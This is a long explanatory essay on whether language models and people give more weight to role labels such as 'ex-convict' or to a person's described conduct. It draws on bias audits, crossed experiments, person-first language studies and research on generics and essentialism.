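# How language models weigh role labels against a person's described conduct

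## What it means for a role label to outweigh described conduct

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly score job applicants, rank families who need housing, and give opinions on whether a stranger sounds trustworthy. They base these judgments on written descriptions, which can present the same man through a role label or through his conduct. "Daniel is an ex-convict" puts him in a category. "Daniel served eight months for theft in 2015, and last spring he found a wallet on a bus and took it back to its owner" describes what he did. Many real descriptions contain both, so a model's judgment depends partly on how much weight it gives each.

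"Ex-convict" is a role label, a noun that places a person in a social category based on a past act, a condition, a legal status or an occupation. The sentence about the prison term and the wallet is described conduct, a statement of what this particular person did. Psychologists make a similar but broader distinction. *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024) distinguishes categorical information, such as race, sex, age, religion and occupation, from individuating information, meaning facts about the individual such as past behaviour or hobbies. A typical study tells readers that Tom is German and keeps missing deadlines, then asks how industrious he is. A high rating suggests that the reader relied on the stereotype of Germans, while a low rating suggests that the reader relied on Tom's record. Role labels are categorical information, and described conduct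 is the main form of individuating information here.

### How a model comes to judge a person

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Much of that text is about people, so the model learns how writers talk about felons and nurses. The developer then gives it further training, called post-training, which shapes how it answers questions and which ones it declines. After that, anyone can give it a description of a person and a question, and it will return a score, a choice or an opinion.

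The description may be a file or a vignette, a short account of a person that an experimenter can alter one element at a time. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, each of four models scored 210 résumés 20 times. Some résumés included evidence for a particular qualification, such as a line about having written database queries, and others omitted it. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models used the files of real households experiencing homelessness to rank the households for help. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025), models read vignettes about people with conditions such as schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, then answered questions such as whether they would let the person described work closely with them.

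Models can judge people from conduct when they have nothing else. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without role labels. A model saw two people, each described by a single act, and picked the morally better one. The study used thousands of these choices to rate 229 acts on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players from their wins and losses. The models then compared people described by two acts, and the sum of a person's two act ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. The experiment doesn't show how well the act ratings would predict the models' judgments if the prompt also included a role label.

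### What counts as a role label

A good way to sort role labels is by what makes them correct. "Felon" is correct because of a past act and a court's verdict on it, and in ordinary use it stays correct however the person behaves afterwards. "Addict" depends on a condition, which can ease or end. "Refugee" depends on a legal status, which people qualify for mostly because of what others did or threatened to do. "Nurse" depends on an occupation, which involves training and a job. Some labels fit more than one category. "Criminal" can mean a man with one old conviction or a man who makes his living from crime.

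The sorting matters because each label stands for a different fact, which a writer can state without the noun: "convicted of theft in 2015", "dependent on alcohol for the past four years", "received asylum in March", "works on a hospital ward". The kind of fact also affects what someone judging the person could fairly infer from the label. Information is diagnostic when it changes the probability of the thing being judged. A theft conviction may be diagnostic of whether someone will steal again, but it is much harder to see how refugee status would be diagnostic of honesty.

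Demographic categories (woman, German, sixty-year-old) fall outside the definition of a role label, although researchers often pool the two. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan collected the characteristics that four models associate with 87 social categories, including gender, race and occupation. Pooling makes sense for mapping stereotypes, but it is less helpful for asking how much weight a label deserves, because an employer can infer something about skills from "nurse" but not from "woman". Trait adjectives such as "dishonest" also fall outside the definition, because they already state the judgment the model is supposed to make. So do plain descriptions such as "works nights at a hospital", which state a fact without naming a role.

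### What "outweigh" can mean

The claim that a label outweighs conduct can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most literal claim is about size: changing the label moves the judgment further than changing the conduct does.

A different claim is that the label still affects the judgment when the description already states the facts that justify the label. If the description includes a theft conviction, the word "criminal" adds little or no information, so any further drop in trust comes from the word itself. This drop, the residual label effect, can be far smaller than the effect of conduct and still be a problem, because it is hard to justify.

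The label can also change what a reader takes an act to show, which is the interpretive effect. A teacher who returns a wallet looks honest, while an ex-convict who does the same may look as if he hoped for a reward. A model could make this mistake even if it gave conduct a great deal of weight, because the label would already have affected how it interpreted the conduct.

### A worked example

To separate the effect of a label from the effect of conduct, an experimenter needs a crossed design, in which every label appears with every act. Suppose a model reads about a man who is either a teacher or an ex-convict, and who either returns or keeps a wallet he found. It then rates his trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The ratings in this table are invented.

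| | Returned the wallet | Kept the wallet | Difference made by conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Ex-convict | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Difference made by label | 0.6 | 1.4 | |

The conduct effect is the average of the two differences in the right-hand column, (2.8 + 3.6) / 2 = 3.2. The label effect is the average of the two in the bottom row, (0.6 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.0. The conduct effect is therefore about three times as large as the label effect here. The label effect minus the conduct effect always equals the score of the teacher who kept the wallet minus the score of the ex-convict who returned it, which here is 1.0 − 3.2 = 3.4 − 5.6 = −2.2. The label therefore outweighs the conduct in size only if the teacher who kept the wallet scores higher than the ex-convict who returned it.

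Changing the label from teacher to ex-convict lowers the rating by 0.6 after good conduct and by 1.4 after bad conduct, and the difference of 0.8 is the interaction. The model may be treating a kept wallet as a lapse in a teacher and as confirmation of bad character in an ex-convict, but the scale alone could also produce this pattern, because the teacher's rating of 6.2 out of 7 after good conduct leaves little room for a larger gap. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) had a similar problem when it crossed roles with moral acts, although its roles belonged to the user asking the question, not the person being judged. Many ratings of the gravest acts were already near the top of the scale, so those acts revealed less about the effect of the roles.

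A better way to test the interpretive effect is to ask the model directly what the act shows. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) uses roughly this kind of measure. It presents a model with a person's success or failure and records whether the model favours internal causes (effort, ability) or external ones (difficulty, luck), and whether the balance shifts with the person's gender or nationality. The same measure could be used to test whether the balance shifts with role nouns.

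The size of a label effect also depends on the design of the experiment. Political scientists use large crossed experiments, called conjoint experiments, and summarise each attribute's effect by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* that the AMCE averages over the mix of other attributes in the experiment, while a conditional AMCE holds some of them fixed. In the wallet table, the label's conditional effect is 0.6 for men who returned the wallet and 1.4 for men who did not, so the average is 1.0 when the two groups are the same size. If nine out of ten men in the study returned it, the average would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.68, even though the model's judgement of each man would be the same.

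The choice of act matters even more. If the example used a murder instead of the wallet, conduct would probably outweigh any label, but a label may well outweigh an act as minor as borrowing a pen. Zhang and colleagues found that extreme acts also carry extra weight when combined with other acts. In all ten models, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked above people with two minor virtues, by 35 Elo points on average, although the separate ratings of their acts added up to nearly the same total. The claim that labels outweigh conduct therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which labels and which acts.

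### Separating the noun from the fact behind it

Repeating the experiment in the wallet table cannot isolate a residual label effect, because "ex-convict" implies that a court once convicted the man and "teacher" does not. The label effect of 1.0 therefore combines the effect of the word with that of the conviction, which a careful judge might reasonably count. It also includes any favorable effect of "teacher" compared with no stated occupation.

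Measuring the label's own effect requires two descriptions that report the same fact, such as "convicted of theft in 2015" and "a criminal, convicted of theft in 2015". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man who returns the wallet gets 5.7 under the first description and 5.3 under the second. The residual label effect is then 0.4. If he gets 5.7 under both, the noun has added nothing. The extra comparison is necessary because the same wallet table is compatible with either result. It is imperfect, since a reader could take "a criminal" to mean that the man is still stealing, and nouns do tend to suggest permanence to people.

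### What an audit of labels alone can show

Many audits of language models change the label and hold everything else fixed. In *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), one template describes an emergency patient with severe abdominal pain, slots in a stigmatised label, and asks whether the patient is a drug seeker. In a sentencing test from *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), the only thing that changes is whether the defendant is a doctor or a receptionist. (People tend to give the doctor the longer sentence, so a prestigious label is not always an advantage.)

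An audit like this covers at most one column of the wallet table. It might find that the ex-convict loses 0.6 after returning the wallet, which would be a real finding about labels. But because the person always returns the wallet in the audit's story, the audit doesn't measure the effect of conduct and cannot show whether the label outweighs it.

An audit's result will also depend on how much else the prompt contains. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared vague descriptions of students with ones that gave concrete metrics. Average bias across the social groups was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones. On one question, the direction of the bias also reversed. Models blamed immigrant students more than a comparison student for lack of effort when the descriptions were vaguely positive (a difference of −0.25), but were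 more sympathetic to the immigrants when given neutral metrics (+0.30). An audit that uses prompts with little detail may therefore overstate the effect labels would have in a full file, and might even get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Experiments that vary both

No published experiment on language models appears to vary labels such as criminal, addict or refugee independently of described conduct and then ask for a judgment of character. The closest is a study of immigration decisions, *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025), which gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of imaginary applicants for admission to the United States and had them choose one from each pair. The applicants varied in nine attributes, including profession, which ranged from janitor and waiter to nurse and doctor, and earlier travel to the country, which could include having entered once without legal authorization.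 Occupational labels and a piece of conduct therefore varied independently. For comparison, Mao and Zhao reanalysed people's choices in an earlier experiment with the same attributes.

The statistical model gives each attribute a coefficient, adds these up to score each applicant, and converts the difference between two applicants' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. For GPT-3.5, the coefficient for "doctor" is 1.95 higher than the one for "janitor". The chance of picking the doctor over an otherwise identical janitor is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−1.95), or about 88%, against 12% for the janitor. The table reports the difference between those two chances in percentage points.

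| Who chose | Doctor compared with janitor | Earlier unauthorised entry |
|---|---|---|
| People | +34.9 | −28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +74.7 | −34.7 |
| GPT-4 | +86.8 | rejected almost every time |

For GPT-3.5, the job label moved the choice about twice as far as the conduct did. For GPT-4, conduct nearly determined the choice by itself, even though the model's preference for doctors was the strongest of the three. People gave label and conduct roughly similar weight. But these results compare doctors with janitors, which is a very wide contrast. Between a waiter and a janitor, GPT-3.5's coefficient of 0.39 implies a gap of only about 19 points, well below the effect of an unauthorised entry. The preference for doctors is also not obviously a mistake, since an immigration officer might have good reason to care what work an applicant can do. Both models are now old.

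Mao and Zhao estimated only average effects, so their results don't show whether an unauthorised entry hurts a janitor's chances more than a doctor's. Their closest evidence of an interpretive effect is an interview in which GPT-3.5 suggested that an applicant fleeing persecution who had often visited the United States might not be sincere, because they had passed up earlier chances to seek asylum. On this reasoning, a tourist trip that would look harmless in a job seeker counts against an asylum seeker. A model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence of what caused the choice, but a crossed analysis could check for the pattern.

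Such an analysis might not carry over from one model to the next. Hung and colleagues reran the immigration experiment and five others with later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructing the model each time to answer as a particular survey respondent. On immigration, the direction of the average effects agreed very well with people's, though no model met the researchers' standard for the size of effects. Across the six studies, conditional effects, where an interpretive effect would appear, matched people's less well than average effects did. Switching models often changed an estimate by more than ordinary sampling error would.

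The word "criminal" appears in another kind of crossed experiment, the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Its characters fall into tiers of social status, with executives and doctors at the top and criminals and homeless people at the bottom (*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, 2024). It also varies whether pedestrians cross lawfully or jaywalk, a minor form of conduct (*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, 2024). *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on these dilemmas and found that the balance between status and lawfulness varied widely. In people's choices, the average effect of higher status is about 0.3 and that of lawful crossing is 0.3 to 0.4. For most models in the GPT-4o family, the effect of lawful crossing was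 about 0.8. For two small Google models, Gemma 7B and its 1.1 update, the effect of status was 0.3 and that of lawfulness was roughly zero, so the label outweighed the conduct in size of effect. Three Claude models tended to spare the low-status characters instead (−0.3).

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations and found that larger models make choices closer to those people make. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21%. That distance combines all nine factors in the dilemmas, so a model that gives status more weight than people do can be as far from human preferences as one that gives lawfulness less. A model that matched human preferences exactly would still be influenced by labels, because people also favour the executive over the homeless man.

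Deciding whom to trust is very different from choosing whom to spare. The closest experiment on trust that varies labels and described traits independently uses demographic categories instead of role nouns. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations with five models. The simulations described a person, such as a manager, borrower or babysitter, as having high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, and stated the person's age, sex and religion. In the manager scenario, the models' scores differed by an average of 3.58 points between the high-competence and low-competence descriptions, compared with 1.57 points for human participants, and the demographic categories made little difference. Those categories mattered more in decisions about money, where most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man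 than to a woman. Repeating the experiment with labels such as "nurse" and "ex-convict" instead of ages and religions, and with acts instead of general descriptions of competence, would supply most of the missing evidence.

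## What a noun adds to a description of the same facts

Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether a noun changes people's judgments when the facts stay the same. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, Gelman and Heyman (1999) told 115 children aged five and seven about imaginary people with some habit or belief, such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children then heard a noun for it ("She is a carrot-eater"), while the other half heard a verb phrase ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). The children who heard the noun judged the characteristic to be significantly more stable, both over time and in different situations.

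The verb phrase leaves out no facts, and "whenever she can" is, if anything, a stronger claim than the noun about how often Rose eats carrots. The children are also very unlikely to have had a stereotype of carrot-eaters, since the category was new to them. The extra stability seems to have come from the noun form.

Real role labels come with stereotypes. Six later studies, with 491 people in all, used familiar categories, including religion, athletics, sexual preference and drinking. They made an even smaller change, from adjective to noun, as in "Mark is homosexual" and "Mark is a homosexual". Participants, who read the descriptions in Italian or German, were more likely after a noun to infer things that fitted the description and less likely to infer things that didn't. They were also less inclined to classify the person differently, and they saw the preferences that fitted the label as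 more deeply rooted.

The reluctance to draw inferences that don't fit the noun bears most on conduct. If it carries over from preferences to acts, someone who has read that Daniel is an ex-convict will be slower to conclude that he is honest from the fact that he returned the wallet. This effect on interpretation wouldn't require the reader to dislike ex-convicts.

### Deep natures or speakers' choices

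The usual explanation is essentialism, the belief that members of a kind share a deep and lasting nature that explains what they do. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) explain how children might come to think this way about social groups. Children hear generics, which are statements about a category as a whole, such as "boys play baseball". By about two and a half, they understand that such a sentence refers to a kind and not to particular boys. They assume that a kind people talk about must exist independently of the talk. Since they already expect some social categories to mark fundamental differences between people, they conclude that the category they are hearing about is one of these, and that its members share features they were born with and can't easily lose.

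Once a listener believes in a kind of person, hearing the noun applied to Rose leads the listener to place her in that kind and to expect her to have its features and keep them.

The best evidence for the part about generics comes from experiments with an invented people called Zarpies. Children look through a 16-page picture book that shows one Zarpie at a time. Some hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who hear the generic version later believe more strongly that Zarpies are born with their habits, would have them wherever they grew up, and couldn't behave otherwise. Related studies have found the effect in adults and in children aged four to nine, and it lasts for at least several days. Even when one speaker says that Zarpies have striped hair and another says that they don't, children come away with stronger beliefs of this kind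 than when the speakers agree about the hair but one of them insists on saying "this Zarpie".

"This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs" contains the noun, but it has much less effect than the generic "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Similarly, in studies of family conversations, how often parents used gender or race labels did not predict how essentialist or biased their children were, but the share of those labels that was generic did. So generics, rather than nouns themselves, plausibly build up a belief about the kind, and people then apply that belief to anyone called by the noun. This account fits "criminal" and "addict", because adults have heard years of sentences about what criminals and addicts are like. It fits "carrot-eater" less well, because nobody had told the children anything about carrot-eaters in general. Essentialists could reply that children look for real kinds, as Rhodes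 and colleagues believe, and that an unfamiliar noun suggests to them that one exists.

A rival explanation relies on the speaker's choice of words rather than on deep natures. Someone who calls Rose a carrot-eater could have said that she eats carrots, so a listener may infer that the speaker chose the noun because the habit is very frequent or an important fact about her. Frequency probably doesn't explain the children's answers, because "whenever she can" already expresses it, but importance could well explain them.

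There is good evidence that listeners reason about word choice in this way, at least with generics. In one experiment, children who heard that Zarpies are good at painting inferred that another group, the Gorps, are not, but they did so reliably only when the speaker seemed to know about both groups. Word choice also reflects what a speaker thinks. In the last of the six noun-and-adjective studies, people who attributed a characteristic to genes rather than training used more nouns and fewer adjectives. Parents whom researchers had led to see a group in essentialist terms used more generics when talking about it with their children.

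This makes the two explanations hard to distinguish, because what a listener learns from the noun may be that the speaker has an essentialist view of the person. A test could separate them by removing the speaker's choice of word, for example by having a clerk fill in a form on which the only available box is "offender". Once readers know about the form, the word should lose most of its effect if they treat nouns as signals of the speaker's view, but keep most of it if the noun sets off essentialist thinking by itself.

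Both explanations give some reason to expect that person-first wording, such as "person with a conviction", would weaken the effect. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that people essentialise categories with plain names, like "boys", but not those that need a long phrase, like "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". And a speaker who chooses the longer person-first phrase is probably signalling that there is more to know about the person than the conviction.

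### Experiments on stigmatising nouns

The best-known experiment on such wording is about drug use. In *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, Kelly and Westerhoff (2010) recruited 516 clinicians, about two thirds of them with doctorates, at two mental health conferences. Each read one of two versions of a vignette, which described the character either as "a substance abuser" or as "having a substance use disorder", and then rated their agreement with statements that formed three scales.

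The label made a detectable difference on only one of the three scales. Clinicians who had read "substance abuser" agreed more that the character was to blame for his condition and that punitive measures were appropriate. They did not differ detectably in how much of a threat they thought he posed, or in how far they saw him as a victim in need of treatment. Answers to the questions on the victim scale were only loosely related (an internal consistency of 0.64, where 1 is perfect), so it may have missed a small effect. The threat scale was the most consistent of the three, at 0.86, so its null result is harder to dismiss. *The value of person-first language in forensic mental health services* (Tomlin, Mitisheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects in this experiment and a companion study as small to medium.

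So the wording changed how much blame the experts assigned, but not how dangerous they thought the man was. The noun may not have caused this, because "abuser" contains the word "abuse", while "disorder" suggests an illness. The two versions would differ in this way even if both used a noun or neither did. Gelman and Heyman's experiment didn't have this problem, because both versions mentioned carrots and eating.

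Much of the research on person-first wording changes the described facts along with the noun. Tomlin, Mitisheva and colleagues (2025), in *Person-First, Recovery-Oriented Language and Public Attitudes*, compared "mentally disordered offender" and "forensic mental health patient" with "person working towards recovery using forensic mental health services" in a sample of 668 British adults. The long phrase reduced participants' desire to keep their distance. But "working towards recovery" describes what the person is doing, so the experiment added good conduct when it removed the noun.

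The comparison between "felon" and "person with a felony conviction" is better, since both state the same legal fact. The advocacy organisation FWD.us tested such wording in news reports on a representative sample of 2,800 Americans. According to Tomlin and colleagues, 68% of those who read the criminal labels chose negative associations such as "dangerous", compared with 50% of those who read the person-first versions. The difference is large, but participants were choosing associations with a term, and wording can easily affect the answer in that kind of task.

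Judgments of risk seem more resistant to wording. In 2017, the criminologists Denver, Pickett and Bushway ran two experiments, with 996 and 1,540 adults, that compared "offender" wording with person-first wording and also varied the offence. Schumann and Zohny (2025), in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, report that person-first wording lowered the perceived risk that violent offenders would reoffend by 0.21 standard deviations but made no difference for property and drug offences. The effect on violent offences is small. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who saw the "offender" wording would give the higher estimate of risk about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

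Effects in other studies are often larger. Schumann and Zohny cite a difference of 0.61 standard deviations in sympathy and willingness to help between "addicts" and "people with addiction". They also cite a test of twelve pairs of terms in which person-first wording improved impressions for only two, "person with leprosy" and "person with psychosis". The results vary so much that an average effect of "person-first language" wouldn't mean very much.

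### How large the effect is beside the fact itself

Schumann and Zohny's own experiment directly compares the effect of a noun with the effect of the fact behind it. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. British adults rated "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime" or "most people", and both groups who rated offenders saw the same definition of violent crime. Ratings in the table are on scales from 1 to 5, and higher numbers are worse for the people described.

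| | Most people | People who have committed a violent crime | Violent criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | 2.34 | 3.49 | 3.88 |
| Negative feelings | 1.91 | 3.86 | 4.25 |
| Unwillingness to have contact | 2.92 | 4.08 | 4.50 |

The second column adds the violent crime, and the third adds the noun. The crime shifts ratings of negative stereotypes by 1.15 points, and the noun shifts them by 0.39. The shifts are 1.95 and 0.39 for negative feelings, and 1.16 and 0.42 for contact. The crime's effect is therefore roughly three to five times as large as the noun's. Still, the noun shifts these ratings by half a standard deviation or slightly more, which is much larger than the effect on judgments of risk in the 2017 experiments.

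Some of the 0.39 may not be a pure effect of the noun. "Violent criminals" might suggest people who offend repeatedly, while "have committed a violent crime" is true of someone who did it once, so readers who took the words this way were making a fairly sensible inference about facts. The exclusions may also have biased the results. Schumann and Zohny dropped participants who couldn't recall which term they had read. Of the 136 people who had read "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 remembered it as "violent criminals", and nobody made the opposite mistake. This mistake therefore excluded about a third of one group and nobody from the other. A less strict analysis of 673 people gave mostly the same results.

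Within a few minutes, about a third of readers misremembered a careful phrase as the noun, which suggests that changing the wording of a file may do little to change how people think about the person in it.

In the same experiment, person-first wording slightly backfired for physical disability. Participants gave "people with a physical disability" lower ratings on positive traits than "the physically disabled" (3.49 against 3.79) and dehumanised them a little more (2.38 against 2.21). Negative stereotypes, negative feelings and willingness to have contact didn't change. Participants had rated both groups more favourably than "most people", so there was little stigma for the wording to remove.

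### Null results and vivid facts

One objection is that wording stops mattering once readers know something vivid about what the person did. A recent experiment on sexual offences seems at first to support this strongly. In *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions*, Robles, Cheema and colleagues (2026) showed 297 adults a news announcement about the release of a man convicted of a sexual offence. The announcement used one of four wordings: person-first language, "sex offender", a diagnostic term such as "pedophile", or a term for the offence such as "rapist". The victim was either an adult or a child. The wording had no significant effect on any measure, including social distance, expected reoffending, sentencing and the prospects of treatment. Average estimates of the chance of another sexual offence ranged from 57% to 65% across the eight versions. The highest was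 for a person-first version, and the second highest was not for one of the harshest terms either.

Robles and colleagues suggest that attitudes to such offences are so negative that a label can do little to worsen them. Their data only partly support this, since an average of about 60% on a scale that runs to 100% leaves plenty of room. The experiment may simply have been too small. Each wording had only about 75 readers, so an effect of 0.21 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. The experiment also didn't detect the harsher judgement of offences against children that other studies have repeatedly found. Because the announcements deliberately gave very little detail about the offence, the experiment can't show that vivid detail outweighed the label. Some earlier studies found more support for punitive policies when the "sex offender" label was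 used, while a British study found no difference.

The null result for clinical conditions is also weaker evidence against a noun effect than it appears. Roberts and Horne (2018), in *The effect of trait labels on the perception of clinical disorders*, tried to extend the carrot-eater finding to real disorders by asking people how stable someone's symptoms were. It made no difference whether the person was "having depression" or "feeling extremely depressed". But "depression" names a condition, while "carrot-eater" names a person, so the equivalent label would be "a depressive". Robles and colleagues note in their review that undergraduates in Reynaert and Gelman's 2007 study judged mental illnesses to be more permanent when the description used "is a" than when it used an adjective or "has". The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the noun naming the person.

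The objection is hardest to reconcile with the 2017 experiments. Violence is surely more vivid than a drug or property offence, so if the objection were right, wording should matter least for violent offenders. But they were the only group for whom it mattered. Perhaps "offender" brings a violent stereotype to mind, and readers apply it only when the offence fits.

A proper test of the objection would vary both the noun and the amount of detail about the person's conduct, and none of these experiments did. Some version of the objection is probably right, since real files often contain much more than the label, such as later credentials that offset a conviction, and concrete details did reduce language models' bias in the audit of educational counselling. But in Schumann and Zohny's table, the noun still had an effect even though the crime had a far larger one.

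### Whether models respond to grammatical form

A language model learns from the same kinds of sentence that children hear, so it might pick up the same habits of inference. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that small changes in wording affect a model's conclusions. It repeats, with language models, an experiment in which children aged four and over heard that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" have an unfamiliar property, and then decided whether a particular bear has it. Children extend the property most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears" alone, and least readily after "some bears".

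The researchers screened ten models that can process both images and text. Only two, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, reliably recognised the relevant objects and used "all" and "some" correctly. These two then answered 12,000 questions in text and 60,000 with pictures, such as whether "my bear" has the T9 hormone given that bears have it. The properties were invented so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about bears. The probabilities that both models assigned to "yes" followed the children's ordering.

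The models' internal activity suggested that the models were responding to more than particular words. In the middle layers of the larger model, the representation of "every bear is daxable" was close to that of "all bears are daxable", and that of "a bear is daxable" was close to that of the generic "bears are daxable", despite the different wording. The researchers didn't test whether altering this activity changed the answers, so it may not be what produces them.

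Work on which generics models accept shows a similar mix of likeness and difference. People's judgments depend partly on prevalence, which is how common a property is within the kind, and partly on cue validity, which is how strongly the property points to that kind instead of similar ones. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to human ratings:

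A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable the statement is (from −3 to +3), P is prevalence (0 to 100) and C is cue validity (−3 to +3). If only 10% of a kind have a property but it is distinctive of the kind (C = 2), the formula gives −1.81 + 0.4 + 2.32 − 0.2 = 0.71, so people tend to accept the generic. If the property isn't distinctive (C = −1), the result is −2.47 and they reject it. At a prevalence of 90%, the scores are 2.31 and 1.53, so distinctiveness matters much less. This is how people can accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, and they could accept a statement such as "felons are violent" in the same way.

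The twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested combined the two factors roughly as people do, though less clearly, and the factual truth of the statement had the most influence on their responses. Psychologists have argued that people need little evidence to accept a generic about danger. The models, by contrast, identified which properties were dangerous or otherwise striking but gave them almost no extra weight. If that held for social categories, models might be less prone than people to accept frightening generalisations about criminals.

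Models can also read too much into a generic statement. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated scientific conclusions in generic form as applying more widely than laypeople did.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to nouns that describe a person. In the bear experiment, the model learns something about a kind and applies it to a member. When told "Daniel is a thief", it learns that one man belongs to a kind, and has to judge how long his dishonesty will last and what else about him that dishonesty explains. The bear experiment also used invented properties, which excluded the stereotypes that make "thief" a concern, and only two models, both small, passed its entry tests.

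Nobody seems to have run the carrot-eater experiment on a language model, comparing "Daniel is a thief" with "Daniel steals whenever he can". Researchers have tested models on loaded wording in medical notes, but the stigmatising note in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) combines language of doubt, blame and disparagement, so a change in the model's decision couldn't be attributed to a noun alone.

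## How people combine a category with what a person did

In 1980, Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn reported that a short account of a person's behaviour could displace a sex stereotype. Students read about a man or a woman and judged how assertive the person was. When they knew little more than the person's sex, they expected the man to be more assertive. When they read about one assertive act, such as interrupting a classmate who was dominating a discussion, they rated the man and the woman about the same. Two years later, Locksley, Hepburn and Ortiz described this kind of result as an instance of the base-rate fallacy, in which people give too little weight to what is common in a group once they have details about an individual.

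Later research mostly supports the 1980 finding, at least when people give explicit ratings. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Kunda and Thagard, in which highly diagnostic information about an individual had an average effect of r = 0.71 on people's judgments when they also knew the individual's category. The category had an average effect of only r = 0.25, even when people knew nothing else about the individual.

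With two groups of equal size, the r of 0.71 for conduct corresponds to a difference of about two standard deviations between the groups' average ratings, and the r of 0.25 for category to about half of one. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who saw the better conduct would give the higher rating about 92% of the time. When the groups differ by category instead, the reader who saw the more favoured category would give the higher rating only about 64% of the time.

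This comparison somewhat overstates the influence of conduct, because the 0.71 covers only information that was highly relevant to the question, and experimenters choose how much their good and bad examples differ. In one experiment that Rubinstein and Jussim reanalysed, participants rated an excellent college applicant 3.69 standard deviations more competent than a weak one of the same race.

### How a label can change the meaning of an act

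A category can affect what people think they have seen, which averages of this kind leave out because they treat the category and the conduct as separate influences. In a 1980 experiment by Sagar and Schofield, people interpreted a push as violent when the person pushing was Black and as playful when he was white.

Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense of People*, explain such results with a parallel-constraint model, a network of concepts that includes the label, the act and the traits. Each concept has an activation, a number for how strongly the reader applies it to the person. Concepts that fit together raise each other's activation, and those that conflict lower it. All the activations change in parallel, round after round, until they settle.

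A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Daniel, the ex-convict from the first section, shoves someone. The reader knows the label and the shove, and has to work out three things: whether Daniel is aggressive, whether the shove was violent, and whether it was playful. The shove by itself supports the violent and playful readings equally, at 0.3 each. "Ex-convict" adds 0.45 to "aggressive", while "teacher" adds nothing. Links of strength 0.2 connect the three inferred concepts, so in each round their new activations are:

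- aggressive = label + 0.2 × violent − 0.2 × playful
- violent = 0.3 + 0.2 × aggressive − 0.2 × playful
- playful = 0.3 − 0.2 × aggressive − 0.2 × violent

If all three start at zero, they develop as follows.

| | Aggressive | Violent | Playful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-convict, round 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ex-convict, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Ex-convict, round 3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
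| Ex-convict, settled | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Teacher, settled | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The teacher's shove stays ambiguous, and it leaves "aggressive" at zero because the two readings cancel out. Daniel's shove looks three times as violent as playful, and it raises "aggressive" from 0.45 to 0.50. The interpretive effect is that the same act counts as evidence of aggression in Daniel but not in the teacher.

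The label would have less effect if the act were clearer, because activations in such networks usually have a maximum. If Daniel had broken someone's jaw, the activation of "violent" would already be near its maximum, and the label could add little.

### Judging a trait and predicting an act

According to theories from around 1990, people start from the stereotype and consider traits and behaviour only if they are motivated to understand the person, or if no stereotype fits. In the rival parallel model, a stereotype has no such priority, and its influence depends entirely on its associations with everything else the reader knows.

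Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin found a result that is hard to explain with a fixed sequence. Their participants read about a construction worker or an accountant who had failed to react to an insult. Participants rated the two men as equally unaggressive, although people usually think of construction workers as more aggressive. They still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch or curse at someone.

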